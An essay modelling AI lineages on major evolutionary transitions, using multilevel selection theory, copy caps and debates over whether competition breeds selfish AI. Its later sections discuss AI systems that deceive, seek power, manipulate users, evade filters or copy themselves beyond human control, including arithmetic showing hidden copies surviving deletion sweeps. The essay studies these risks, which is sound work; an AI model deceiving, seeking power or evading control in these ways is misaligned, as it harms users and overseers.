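# Major evolutionary transitions in individuality as a model for AI lineages that merge or grow

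## Transitions in individuality, AI lineages and limits on copying

In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. An animal's cells descend from cells that lived and divided on their own, and honeybee workers descend from solitary insects whose females each laid their own eggs. An animal's cells still divide, but most cells and bees now contribute to later generations only through the body or colony they belong to.

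Biologists study major transitions in individuality to explain why life comes in nested layers, with cells inside organisms and organisms inside colonies. These transitions may also be a model for AI systems, which people can copy, alter and run in coordinated groups. In both biology and AI, a part is a lower-level unit inside a larger group, such as a cell in a body, an ant in a colony or an AI copy in a coordinated group. A collective is a group of parts considered as a possible unit of selection, whether or not it has become an individual.

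John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the subject its modern form in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They listed eight transitions: molecules gathering in compartments, genes joining into chromosomes, DNA and proteins taking over from RNA, the eukaryotic cell, sex, multicellular organisms, colonies with non-breeding castes, and human societies with language. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, leave out the genetic code, sex and language because these changed how living things store and pass on information without producing a new kind of individual. Lists still differ on borderline cases. Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, includes the origin of societies, while West and colleagues class humans among the groups that have not made a transition.

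### Three transitions

Animals, plants and fungi consist of eukaryotic cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus. Most of the cell's energy comes from mitochondria, which descend from a free-living bacterium. The bacterium's host was an archaeon, a microbe from a separate branch of life. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) estimated when the two joined by dating gene duplications in 135 gene trees with a molecular clock, a method that converts genetic differences into time. The partnership was probably under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes lived 1.67 to 1.8 billion years ago, so the partners had several hundred million years to become more integrated. Kay and colleagues conclude that the host already had a nucleus and an elaborate internal skeleton when the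 bacterium arrived, but other biologists argue that the mitochondrion came early and made the other changes possible.

The partners became unequal. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes the mitochondrion as "an energetic workhorse stripped of most of its genome", controlled by a nucleus that descends from the archaeon.

Multicellular bodies began more simply, when a cell divided and its daughters stayed attached. The cells in the group were therefore genetically identical, apart from rare mutations. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that such a group started out with no conflict over reproduction, because a cell that helped its neighbours reproduce passed on the same genes it would have passed on alone. Specialised cells came later. In some volvocine algae, small green colonies that live in water, large cells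 reproduce while small ones beat their flagella to keep the colony afloat.

In insect colonies, the founder is usually a mother. According to *Supergene regulation of ant social organization* (2025), in the ancestral life cycle of ants a young queen leaves her mother's nest, mates in a swarm and starts a colony alone. Her first daughters become workers, which forage and help raise their sisters. As the colony grows, it switches from producing more workers to raising young queens and males, which leave to found their own colonies. Some ant societies reach several million members. A honeybee colony has one queen and up to 65,000 workers, according to the paper on *SIMplyBee*, a honeybee population simulator.

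Colonies like these gave rise to the word superorganism, meaning a collective whose members act and reproduce through the whole. The word goes back to the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who compared the queen to an egg and the castes to the tissues of a body, and thought of the ant society as "an individual of a higher order". *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* (2025) quotes his comparison at length. An AI superorganism would be a group of copies that serves shared aims in the same way.

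Some biologists now use a stricter test of whether an insect colony is a superorganism. Queens must mate only at the start of adult life and store the sperm, larvae must develop into queens or workers before adulthood, and workers must never mate. Bumblebees were thought to pass until Zhuang, Colgan and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism*, artificially inseminated 30 workers of the buff-tailed bumblebee. Twenty-five of them produced daughters, compared with 27 of 30 queens, though the workers' colonies were far smaller, averaging about 14 workers rather than 137. Workers could also mate naturally. When offered males, none of the 90 workers that stayed in their home colonies mated, but 31 of 90 did after a week alone. Bumblebee colonies have been superorganisms for 25 to 40 million years, and their workers have kept the ability to reproduce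 separately all that time.

West and colleagues set two conditions for a group to count as a new individual. The first is mutual dependence, meaning that units that could once reproduce independently can now do so only within the larger unit. The second is that conflict inside the group is so slight that the whole behaves as if it had a single reproductive interest. Many cooperative groups fail at least one of these conditions. Social aphids have little internal conflict, but their breeders can manage without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another but still have too much conflict. *Dictyostelium* slime moulds, single cells that gather into a fruiting body when conditions are harsh, meet neither condition, because they can live apart for many generations and some cells cheat when they gather. A group of AI copies could cooperate very well and still lack mutual dependence, if anyone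 could separate the copies and run them alone.

The three transitions also differ in who joined whom. Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, a talk built around a table from a 1997 paper, divides transitions into fraternal and egalitarian ones. Fraternal transitions unite related partners, like the cells of a body or the sisters in a colony. Egalitarian transitions unite unrelated partners, like the archaeon and the bacterium. The difference runs through the whole process:

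| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partners | Alike and interchangeable | Unlike and not interchangeable |
| First advantage of joining | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| What holds conflict down | Kinship | Mutual dependence |
| Do some partners give up reproducing? | Yes | No |

Copies of one AI model are about as alike as cells in a body, so a transition among them would be fraternal. A union of models from unrelated lineages would be egalitarian. Rainey also applies the term "egalitarian" to a possible partnership between humans and AI systems that reproduce on their own.

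### Selection in a body and among its cells

All of this depends on natural selection working on more than one kind of unit. The usual statement of what selection needs comes from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Differences in fitness: some variants survive and reproduce more than others.
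3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited, and offers two reformulations of it for different purposes. The summary is attractive because it is general. Inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic, and the members of the population can be molecules, cells, organisms or whole populations.

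Lewontin did not require scarcity for natural selection either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, its share of the population rises even though neither takes anything from the other. Lewontin cites a formal version of the theory that adds a limit on population size, but the limit is there to describe evolution more completely. This matters for any proposal to restrain competition by limiting numbers, because a limit changes how variants compete, but selection can occur without one.

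The lining of the human gullet shows how a body and its cells can both meet the three conditions. By middle age, cells with mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* occupy most of the normal lining. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, sequenced 86 samples from six donors aged 43 to 78 and found such mutations in 70 of them. To see how the mutants spread, they deleted one or both copies of the gene in scattered cells of living mice and followed the descendants. When a cell in the bottom layer divides, each daughter either stays there and divides again or matures, moves to the surface and falls off. The mutant cells divided no faster than their neighbours, but more of their daughters stayed. Cells missing both copies also drove neighbouring normal cells to mature and leave, which made room for more mutants.

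The cells vary, they pass the mutation to their daughters, and carriers leave more descendants. This is natural selection within one animal, and it does not affect how many young the animal has. Animals also meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025) point out that people differ in their susceptibility to cancer, partly inherit the difference, and sometimes die of cancer while still of reproductive age. In the United States, 5.9% of women and 3.5% of men developed cancer before the age of 50, according to figures for 2017 to 2019. Laplane and colleagues check nine kinds of unit against Lewontin's conditions and find that cells, organisms and superorganisms all meet them.

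The *NOTCH1* mutants outcompete other cells but happen to be fairly harmless to the body. In the mice, loss of the gene even slowed tumour growth. More often, selection among cells opposes selection among bodies, and *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* (2007) treats it as the general rule that traits which help a cell compete inside a body harm the body. Koonin accordingly describes selection among the parts as partly suppressed after a transition, but never eliminated. Biologists can calculate how much of a change comes from selection among parts and how much from selection among collectives.

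### What an AI lineage inherits

An AI lineage is a series of AI systems linked by descent through copied weights, code, instructions or memory. Each of these passes on something different.

Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to input. Copying the file that holds them produces a system with the same trained abilities. Further training changes the weights, and every later copy includes those changes. Code is the software that runs the model, connects it to tools and starts new tasks. Instructions are standing text that specifies the model's role or the rules it should follow. Memory consists of notes, records or files that a system keeps from earlier work and can pass to a successor.

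Instructions and memory make AI heredity unlike most heredity in animals. Two systems with identical weights can behave differently if one has different instructions or a longer memory, so a lineage can vary while its weights stay fixed. A system can also pass on what it learned during its working life. Rainey similarly compares retraining, which adds a system's acquired improvements to its next version, to Lamarckian inheritance, the old idea that parents hand down traits they gain in life.

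Rainey does not think this amounts to Darwinian evolution. In Rainey's account, present large language models mostly persist and accumulate changes without reproducing independently. Rainey contrasts them with AI systems that would copy themselves, vary and form evolving populations, but concedes that even then it would be unclear where design ends and evolution begins, and what counts as reproduction. The difficulty already arises with ordinary model releases. If a developer trains a successor from scratch but reuses the old code, the new system inherits the code but none of the weights, so descent among AI systems, unlike descent among bees, is a matter of degree.

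A copy is one running instance of an AI system, with its own working state, so a file of weights on a disk is not a copy. If a company loads one set of weights and uses it for 500 tasks at once, each with its own context and progress, 500 copies are running.

A copy cap is a rule limiting how many AI copies may run at once, either per lineage or in total. It is a simplified form of various proposals to restrict AI replication. If the cap is 1,000 per lineage, ten lineages can run 10,000 copies between them, and growth in one doesn't reduce the number the others may run. If the cap is 1,000 in total, a lineage that runs 600 copies leaves 400 for all the others. Both versions limit the number of copies but not their size, so a system that uses a whole data centre counts the same as one that fits on a laptop.

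### Two questions about a copy cap

A cap on copies might favour large integrated systems. A lineage at its limit gains nothing by trying to run another copy, so its developers, or the systems themselves, might instead try to make each copy larger and more capable, or make the existing copies work together so closely that they function as one. This is an inference from the rule, and the biological record does not obviously support it. Bodies and colonies grew by adding parts, and a honeybee colony limited to 1,000 bees would be very small. A cap might therefore keep collectives too small to benefit much from integration.

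If AI copies do integrate, so that they stop competing with one another and serve a single system, selection among AI systems might end. It might instead move up a level, as it did when honeybee colonies began to survive and reproduce at different rates. The outcome would depend on how many integrated systems there are, whether they differ, and whether some last longer or leave more successors than others.

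## How selection divides between parts and collectives

When selection among parts opposes selection among collectives, the outcome depends on the sizes of the two effects. Biologists usually compare them with the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s. He also wrote the version that separates selection between groups from selection within them, as Lehtonen notes in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*.

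### The two-level Price equation

If offspring inherit a trait faithfully, the equation is:

mean fitness × change in the average trait = covariance between collectives + average covariance within collectives

In symbols, this is w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]. Its terms are:

- w̄, the mean fitness, is the average number of offspring that a part leaves.
- Δz̄ is the change in the average value of the trait from one generation to the next.
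- Cov(W, Z), the between term, compares whole collectives. W is the average fitness of a collective's parts and Z is their average trait.
- E[Cov(w, z)], the within term, compares the parts of each collective with one another, then takes the average over all collectives.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The between term is positive if collectives with more of the trait leave more offspring per part, and negative if they leave fewer. It is zero if the collectives do not differ.

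*Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Shelton and Michod, 2020) also includes a third term, for changes in traits between parent and offspring. Biologists often set this term to zero, but it could be large for AI systems because they can pass on what they learn.

### A worked example

In a simple example, two groups have ten members each. Group A has 8 cooperators and 2 hoarders, and group B has 2 cooperators and 8 hoarders. Cooperation helps everyone in the group, so each cooperator's number of offspring is 3 times the fraction of cooperators in its group. Each hoarder has 0.5 more offspring than a cooperator in the same group.

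| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Offspring per hoarder | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Total offspring | 25 | 10 |
| Cooperator share before | 80% | 20% |
| Cooperator share after | 76.8% | 12% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises from 50% to 58.3% in the whole population, because 25 of the 35 offspring come from group A, where most members cooperate.

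In the equation, each cooperator scores 1 and each hoarder 0, so the average trait is the share of cooperators. Members of A leave 2.5 offspring on average and members of B leave 1, so mean fitness is 1.75. A is 0.75 above the mean in fitness and 0.3 above it in cooperator share, and B is below by the same amounts. The product of the two differences is 0.225 for each group, so the between term, which is the average of these products, is +0.225.

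The within term is calculated from each group's average of fitness times trait, minus the product of its average fitness and average trait. This is 1.92 − 2.00 in A and 0.12 − 0.20 in B, or −0.08 in both. The between and within terms add up to 0.145. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.75 gives 0.083, which is the rise of 8.3 percentage points.

Small changes to the example show what each term depends on:

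| Change to the example | Between term | Within term | Cooperator share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +0.225 | −0.080 | 50% → 58.3% |
| Equal reproduction inside each group | +0.225 | 0 | 50% → 62.9% |
| Group A alone | 0 | −0.080 | 80% → 76.8% |
| All cooperators in A, all hoarders in B | +0.625 | 0 | 50% → 85.7% |
| Five of each in both groups | 0 | −0.125 | 50% → 42.9% |
| Each group cut back to ten members | 0 | −0.056 | 50% → 44.4% |

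With equal reproduction, every member of A leaves 2.5 offspring and every member of B leaves 1. In *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019) call such parts "frozen" because their fitness depends entirely on their collective. The population still evolves, and cooperators spread faster than before. Selection therefore continues when competition among the parts is suppressed, as long as the collectives differ.

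If A were the only group, selection would act only among its members. If the same rule held in later generations, cooperators would be a minority by the seventh, and A would start to shrink once their share fell below 20%. Keeping B would only delay the cooperators' decline. If the two groups never mixed or split, the overall share of cooperators would peak at about 67% in the third generation and then fall, because by then almost everyone would descend from A. Cooperators can keep gaining only if new groups form that differ from one another.

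How members are sorted into groups matters as much as how they behave. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016) explains that grouping like with like leaves less variation within groups and more between them. In the example, sorting alone determines whether cooperators rise to 85.7% or fall to 42.9%.

The last row of the table works like a full copy cap for each lineage. Suppose the groups are AI lineages, each limited to ten copies drawn at random from its offspring. Neither lineage can outgrow the other, so the between term disappears and cooperators decline. If the cap is instead 20 copies in total, drawn at random from all 35 offspring, A gets about 14 and B about 6, and cooperators still rise to about 58.3%. A cap for each lineage can thus remove the advantage of belonging to a cooperative lineage while leaving competition inside lineages intact. This result is arithmetic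 and assumes that lineages compete only through their number of copies. They might also compete by surviving longer or founding new lineages, which a count of copies would not measure.

### Counting parts or counting collectives

Biologists can measure a group's success by how many individuals it produces or by how many new groups it produces. The first approach is called multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), and the second multilevel selection 2 (MLS2). Under MLS2, a honeybee colony's fitness is its number of daughter colonies, however many bees each contains. Damuth and Heisler set out the distinction in 1988, and the philosopher Samir Okasha developed it in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006).

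The choice between MLS1 and MLS2 changes what the terms of the Price equation measure. *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (Bourrat 2023) sets out both versions. In the MLS2 version, one term measures whether collectives with more of the trait leave more offspring collectives, and the other measures how offspring collectives differ from their parents. Selection among the parts no longer has its own term. It appears in the second term, as a tendency for collectives to produce offspring unlike themselves.

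Hermsen (2022), in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, measured selection both ways in one simulation. The simulated organisms moved, competed for resources and could help their neighbours, which reduced their own reproduction. The program had no rule that made them form groups, but when they moved slowly and competed over longer distances than they helped, they gathered into colonies that grew and split in two. Colonies with many helpers tended to divide, while those taken over by non-helpers tended to die out as neighbouring colonies crowded them.

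Hermsen divided the run into 2,000 intervals of 80 generations. In the second half, the average level of helping had settled, but selection continued. Counted by individuals, selection within colonies worked against helping in 97.6% of intervals and selection among colonies favoured it in 98.7%, and the two nearly cancelled out. Counted by colonies, selection favoured the more helpful ones in 82.2% of intervals, and in most of the rest no colony divided or died. Helpful colonies gained about twice as much from dying less often as from dividing more often. Strong selection could likewise be acting at two levels in a population of AI systems that appears stable.

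Okasha uses the two counts to describe the stages of a transition. When cells first cooperate, a group's output of cells and its output of groups are equal measures of its success. Later they are only proportional, and by the end they are independent. Okasha therefore holds that MLS1 and MLS2 are different processes in nature, and that a completed transition moves from MLS1 to MLS2.

Bourrat disagrees, arguing that a collective consists only of its parts, so its long-term success cannot differ from theirs except in unusual cases. In one such case, some collectives leave two offspring that together hold three times as many parts as the parent, while others leave three offspring that together hold twice as many. The first kind is more successful if one counts parts, and the second if one counts collectives. This difference cannot last, because the sizes of the two kinds would keep diverging.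 Starting from 1,000 parts, collectives of the first kind would have nearly 58,000 each after ten generations, and those of the second kind about 17. If size has limits, or affects survival, the two counts give the same result again. Bourrat therefore treats MLS1 and MLS2 as two views of one process, and recommends counting collectives when it is too hard to trace how each part contributes.

Researchers still use both MLS1 and MLS2. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection. Of the 81 they could compare on this point, 36 used MLS1, 36 used MLS2 and nine combined them. The difference could matter a lot in practice for AI. A developer might keep the number of running copies constant while some teams of copies became the template for many new teams and others for none. Counting only the copies would not reveal this until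 the new teams had replaced the old.

### When group differences are by-products

A group can do well just because it contains successful members. If fast deer escape predators more often, a herd of fast deer will outgrow a herd of slow ones, even if no deer benefits from the speed of the others. The Price equation still gives a positive term for selection between groups in this case. Shelton and Michod call such herds pseudo-groups.

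The same could happen with AI systems. Suppose that each fast system leaves two copies and each slow one leaves one. One data centre has eight fast systems and two slow ones, and another has two fast and eight slow. Moving a system from one data centre to the other would not change how many copies it leaves. Yet the between term is 0.09 and the within term is 0.16, so more than a third of the change seems to come from selection among data centres.

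Contextual analysis deals with this problem by regressing a part's fitness on both its own trait and its group's average, which estimates the effect of each with the other held constant. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* (2011) used the method to study aggressive mating. It counted group selection as present only if the average aggression in a male's pool explained some of his fitness beyond what his own aggression explained. For the two data centres, contextual analysis correctly gives an individual effect of 0.25 and a group effect of zero.

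For the cooperators and hoarders, contextual analysis gives a group effect of +0.27 and an individual effect of −0.125. These add up to 0.145, the same total as the Price equation's between-group term of +0.225 and within-group term of −0.08. The divisions differ because each hoarder gains an extra half an offspring and group B has more hoarders, which narrows the gap between the groups. The Price equation includes that narrowing in the between-group term, while contextual analysis counts it as an individual effect.

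A problem with contextual analysis is that it can find a group effect even when all groups produce the same number of offspring. In the example with each group cut back to ten members, it finds an effect of about +0.03. Members of A do better than members of the same type in B because they compete for places against more cooperators, who are weaker rivals. Some biologists would call this group selection because the group affects its members' success, while others would not because the groups themselves do equally well.

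Shelton and Michod report Okasha's conclusion that neither method clearly separates the levels in every case. Martins and Nomura add that researchers cannot tell from the equation alone which level the causes act at, because that depends on the process that produced the numbers. Researchers could often test this process directly in AI copies by moving them between groups and checking whether their success changed.

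### The dispute over fitness decoupling

Richard Michod, an evolutionary biologist who studies the volvocine algae, has proposed a way to tell how far a transition has gone. In a 2003 paper, he and Aurora Nedelcu argued that group fitness "becomes decoupled from the fitness of its lower-level components" as a transition proceeds. At first, a group does well to the extent that its cells do. Then cells begin to cooperate and specialise in ways that lower their own fitness but raise the group's. Michod described this as a transfer of fitness from the cell to the group. Experiments with *Pseudomonas* bacteria seemed to confirm the pattern, since groups became better at persisting while their cells grew less well.

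In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues reject this reading, although three of them had worked on the *Pseudomonas* experiments. The experimenters had measured groups over a whole group generation but cells over only part of one. A cell line that divides quickly for a few days and ruins its group may leave few descendants a month later. Its short-term growth differs from its group's long-term success because the two are measured over different periods, which include different events.

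Bourrat and colleagues prove this using a model in which collectives can grow, shrink, die and release single cells that found new collectives. In time, the proportions of small and large collectives settle, and so does the average number of cells per collective. If the average is 50, a population with twice as many collectives has twice as many cells. The number of cells and the number of collectives must therefore grow at the same rate, so long as both counts include every birth and death at both levels. The exception is again a population whose collectives can grow or shrink without limit.

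Michod's account now relies on counterfactual fitness, which Shelton and Michod define as the fitness a cell would have if it lived alone with the same traits. In a highly integrated alga, this can approach zero while the colony thrives. It can also fall without any selection among the cells of a colony, as in small colonies of identical cells. Shelton and Michod say that critics who deny that the actual fitness of cells falls to zero are attacking a claim that was never part of the models.

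Bourrat and colleagues accept counterfactual fitness (the fitness a part would have alone) as a useful measure, but they don't accept that it is transferred from parts to collectives, because a hypothetical quantity cannot move. They also doubt that a decline in counterfactual fitness explains anything. For example, yeast cells that live in clusters evolve an elongated shape, which lets more cells pack together, while round cells do better alone. Elongated cells would spread in clusters even if they also did better alone, so the loss of solitary fitness is a side effect.

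Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking for collectives that escape a trade-off their ancestors faced. Photosynthesis in cyanobacteria releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme that captures nitrogen from the air. Some single-celled species photosynthesise by day and capture nitrogen at night. *Anabaena*, which grows in chains of cells, does both at once because some of its cells specialise in capturing nitrogen and trade it with the rest. Escapes from trade-offs also occur outside transitions, so Bourrat and colleagues count them as evidence of a transition only where collectives have already formed.

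Counterfactual fitness would be fairly easy to estimate for AI. Researchers could run one copy outside its group and see whether it still worked and was still copied. If it failed, that would be evidence of the mutual dependence that West and colleagues require of a new individual, but it would not show that the copies inside the group had stopped competing.

### Detecting multilevel selection in artificial life

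All these methods require researchers to define the collectives beforehand. That is a drawback in artificial life, the study of software populations that reproduce and mutate, because researchers hope to notice unexpected new kinds of individual. *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection* (Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that Bonetti Franceschi and Volz developed in 2024 for the virus that causes Covid-19. The method needs only genetic sequences and an ancestry tree.

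The method searches for mutations that do well at first and badly later. A mutation that helps parts compete inside a collective should turn up more often than expected by chance. If it also harms the collective, the branches of the tree that carry it should be smaller and die out sooner than others.

Moreno and colleagues tried a test for harm to the collective on simulated epidemics, in which they knew each mutation's true effects. Virus particles were the parts and infected people were the collectives. The mutation of interest made the virus multiply faster inside a person but spread less well to others. In a population of 200,000 people, the test detected the harm in all five runs when both effects were twofold, but in only two of ten runs when they were 10% or 30%. With 1.2 million people, it detected the 30% effect in all five runs but still missed the 10% effect. False alarms were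 rare, with one in the smaller population across 15 runs where the mutation helped the virus inside a person but did not affect spread.

Developers of AI systems could keep exact records of ancestry, which biologists usually have to reconstruct. But a few dozen groups of copies would provide far fewer branches than an epidemic does, so the method would probably detect only very strong effects. It would also miss traits that help both the copy and its group, because it works by finding conflict between the two.

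## Who selects among AI lineages: developers, markets or the systems themselves

AI lineages already meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, at least loosely. Models differ, later models inherit code or weights from earlier ones, and some leave more successors than others. But the conditions do not specify what causes the differences in success. Selection would favour different traits depending on whether developers choose which model to build on, customers choose which one to pay for, or the systems compete to copy themselves.

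### What developers and customers select

Developers choose among models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that when one selection rule dominates in this way, ideas that do not fit it have nowhere to survive.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system that improves coding agents through explicit selection. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, which are software bugs to fix and a set of coding challenges. Agents that score well produce offspring, and the inherited feature under selection is the agent's code. Researchers have also bred prompts with methods such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt,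 according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

Customers and regulators apply further tests once a system is on the market. Boudry thinks that companies, customers and regulators together favour systems that are obedient, helpful and cooperative, even to the point of flattery.

In all these cases a system leaves successors because people value what it does. The number of running copies depends on demand, and a copy gains nothing by starting another copy of itself. Some of a model's success may not come from traits it can pass on. If a phone maker installs one assistant on every phone, that assistant will spread even if its weights are no better than a rival's.

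### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would nevertheless make AI systems selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reconstruct the argument before they criticise it. It has three steps:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on AI systems.
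2. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. Altruism can evolve between relatives, or between partners who repay each other, but Hendrycks doubts that such conditions will hold for AI systems far more capable than people.
3. Companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents in order to beat their rivals, and will leave more decisions to them. Hendrycks expects those agents to be deceptive, to seek power and to have weak moral constraints.

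Hendrycks also points out that over the past few decades, developers have moved from rule-based programs that people could inspect to deep learning systems whose abilities are hard to predict.

Boudry and Friederich accept the first step but think the second changes the meaning of "natural selection". In the broad sense, any process that meets Lewontin's conditions counts, including dog breeding. The claim that selection produces selfishness is about a narrower sense, in which no one guides the process. Breeders of many kinds of dog killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding, so meekness spread.

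Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats qualify only partly, because most choose their own mates. By this standard today's AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. An AI system would go feral, in Boudry and Friederich's terms, if it began copying itself without human supervision. A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous if, for example, an army selects it for lethality, just as people have bred dogs for fighting.

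Market competition, however, can lead to results that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing revealed in 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well, but see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness.

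The comparison with airlines works best for faults that customers notice. Plane crashes are widely reported, but people misled by an AI system may never find out, so they have no reason to switch to a competitor. Market selection could then favour a system that only seems honest, even if every customer wants an honest one.

### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in a 2009 book that a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a clear case, small random changes build up over many generations, and individuals succeed because of their own traits. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating. Boudry and Friederich also count the growth of cells inside an animal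 as marginal, although the spread of cells with *NOTCH1* mutations through the human gullet shows that inherited differences can matter there.

AI lineages are some way from the clear case on each of these dimensions:

| | Clear Darwinian case | AI lineages today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of variation | Small random changes | Retraining and redesign, often in large steps |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | Also from rival lineages and published work |
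| Reasons for success | The individual's own traits | Also the owner's money and access to customers |
| Selection | Unguided | Guided by developers and customers |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important because, even if variation were random, intelligent selectors could steer a lineage towards what they wanted.

They also argue that an AI system that escaped human control might still not evolve blindly, because it could plan its own successors. They suggest that a superintelligent system would be unlikely to leave its future to trial and error.

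This is plausible for a single system with no rivals. If many systems plan their own successors, those whose plans lead to more successors will become more common, whatever they intended. Planning within each lineage would therefore not prevent selection among lineages. Companies also design their products deliberately but can still go out of business.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned about the evolution of AI in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (April 2026). The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open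 environment and human control weakens.

The standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a program that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and Ray set no goal for them. Parasites evolved that saved resources by leaving out the copying instructions and using their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. The programs had almost no intelligence, which is why Müller and colleagues think that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matches human abilities.

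*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives a reason to doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers selected animals and plants for traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on people's ability to control their reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control other species. Each improvement in AI could therefore reduce the advantage that human control depends on.

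Boudry objects that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. After decades of improvement, chess computers beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it provides little evidence about systems that write software and use the internet. Boudry's more general point is sound, since ability and motive are different traits and selection for one need not produce the other. But Müller and colleagues need only the weaker claim that if a harmful tendency appears for any reason, a more capable system will be better at acting on it and harder to stop.

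The two sides also disagree about whether selection among AI models that anyone can download is more like ecology or farming. Müller and colleagues, in passages that Boudry quotes, consider it closer to ecology, because copying and modifying such models takes few resources and many people then shape which versions succeed. Some platforms may select for engagement or for getting past content filters, and attackers may select for skill at attacking. Boudry compares this to medieval agriculture, in which thousands of farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan. Boudry thinks that because the people shaping these models have varied aims, AI systems are less likely to all evolve in the same selfish direction.

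Boudry is right that people still do the selecting, but they do not always intend the traits they select for. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases in which people change a breed just by keeping the animals they prefer. Similarly, a platform that keeps whichever chatbot holds users' attention longest could produce a manipulative one without anyone intending it.

Both sides accept that feral AI would be hard to eliminate, because imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose 100,000 copies of a system are spreading, and one in 1,000 has an inherited trait that helps it hide. If defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, the hidden type rises from 0.1% of the population to about 5%. If the survivors multiply back to 100,000 before each new sweep, the hidden type reaches 71% after the second sweep and 99% after the third. Müller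 and colleagues therefore want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction, since any limit on copying that some systems could evade would also select for evasion.

Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins, like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. That contest is less reassuring than it seems, because it has mostly been between two groups of people. Most computer viruses do not mutate, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and human programmers write most of the improvements.

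Boudry and Friederich think planned changes make AI evolution less Darwinian, while Müller and colleagues think they make it faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that does it. Bacteria do something similar when they take up resistance genes from other lineages. The two views are compatible because planned variation speeds up progress towards whatever selection favours. This is useful while people set the selection criteria, but dangerous if success at copying becomes the criterion.

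### Whether this would be a major transition

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could bring a new major transition, or "Life 2.0". According to The Brighter Side of News, they see early signs of one: AI systems are becoming more complex, developers can pass on improvements by combining parts of models, and teams of agents are starting to work as higher-level units. They also name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the systems and developers' deployment rules still prevent open-ended evolution.

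Evolvable AI could change how information is passed on without producing a new kind of individual, as the genetic code and sex did. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* also distinguishes between these two kinds of change. AI programs that copied themselves and competed would form a new kind of evolving population, but they would remain rivals, like the first free-living cells.

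Only teams of agents bear on individuality, and the evidence that they count as individuals is thin. A developer can usually take a team apart and use its members elsewhere, so the members lack the mutual dependence that West and colleagues require. Today's teams also don't usually reproduce as wholes, except when developers use one as a template for another.

### The exchange of July 2026

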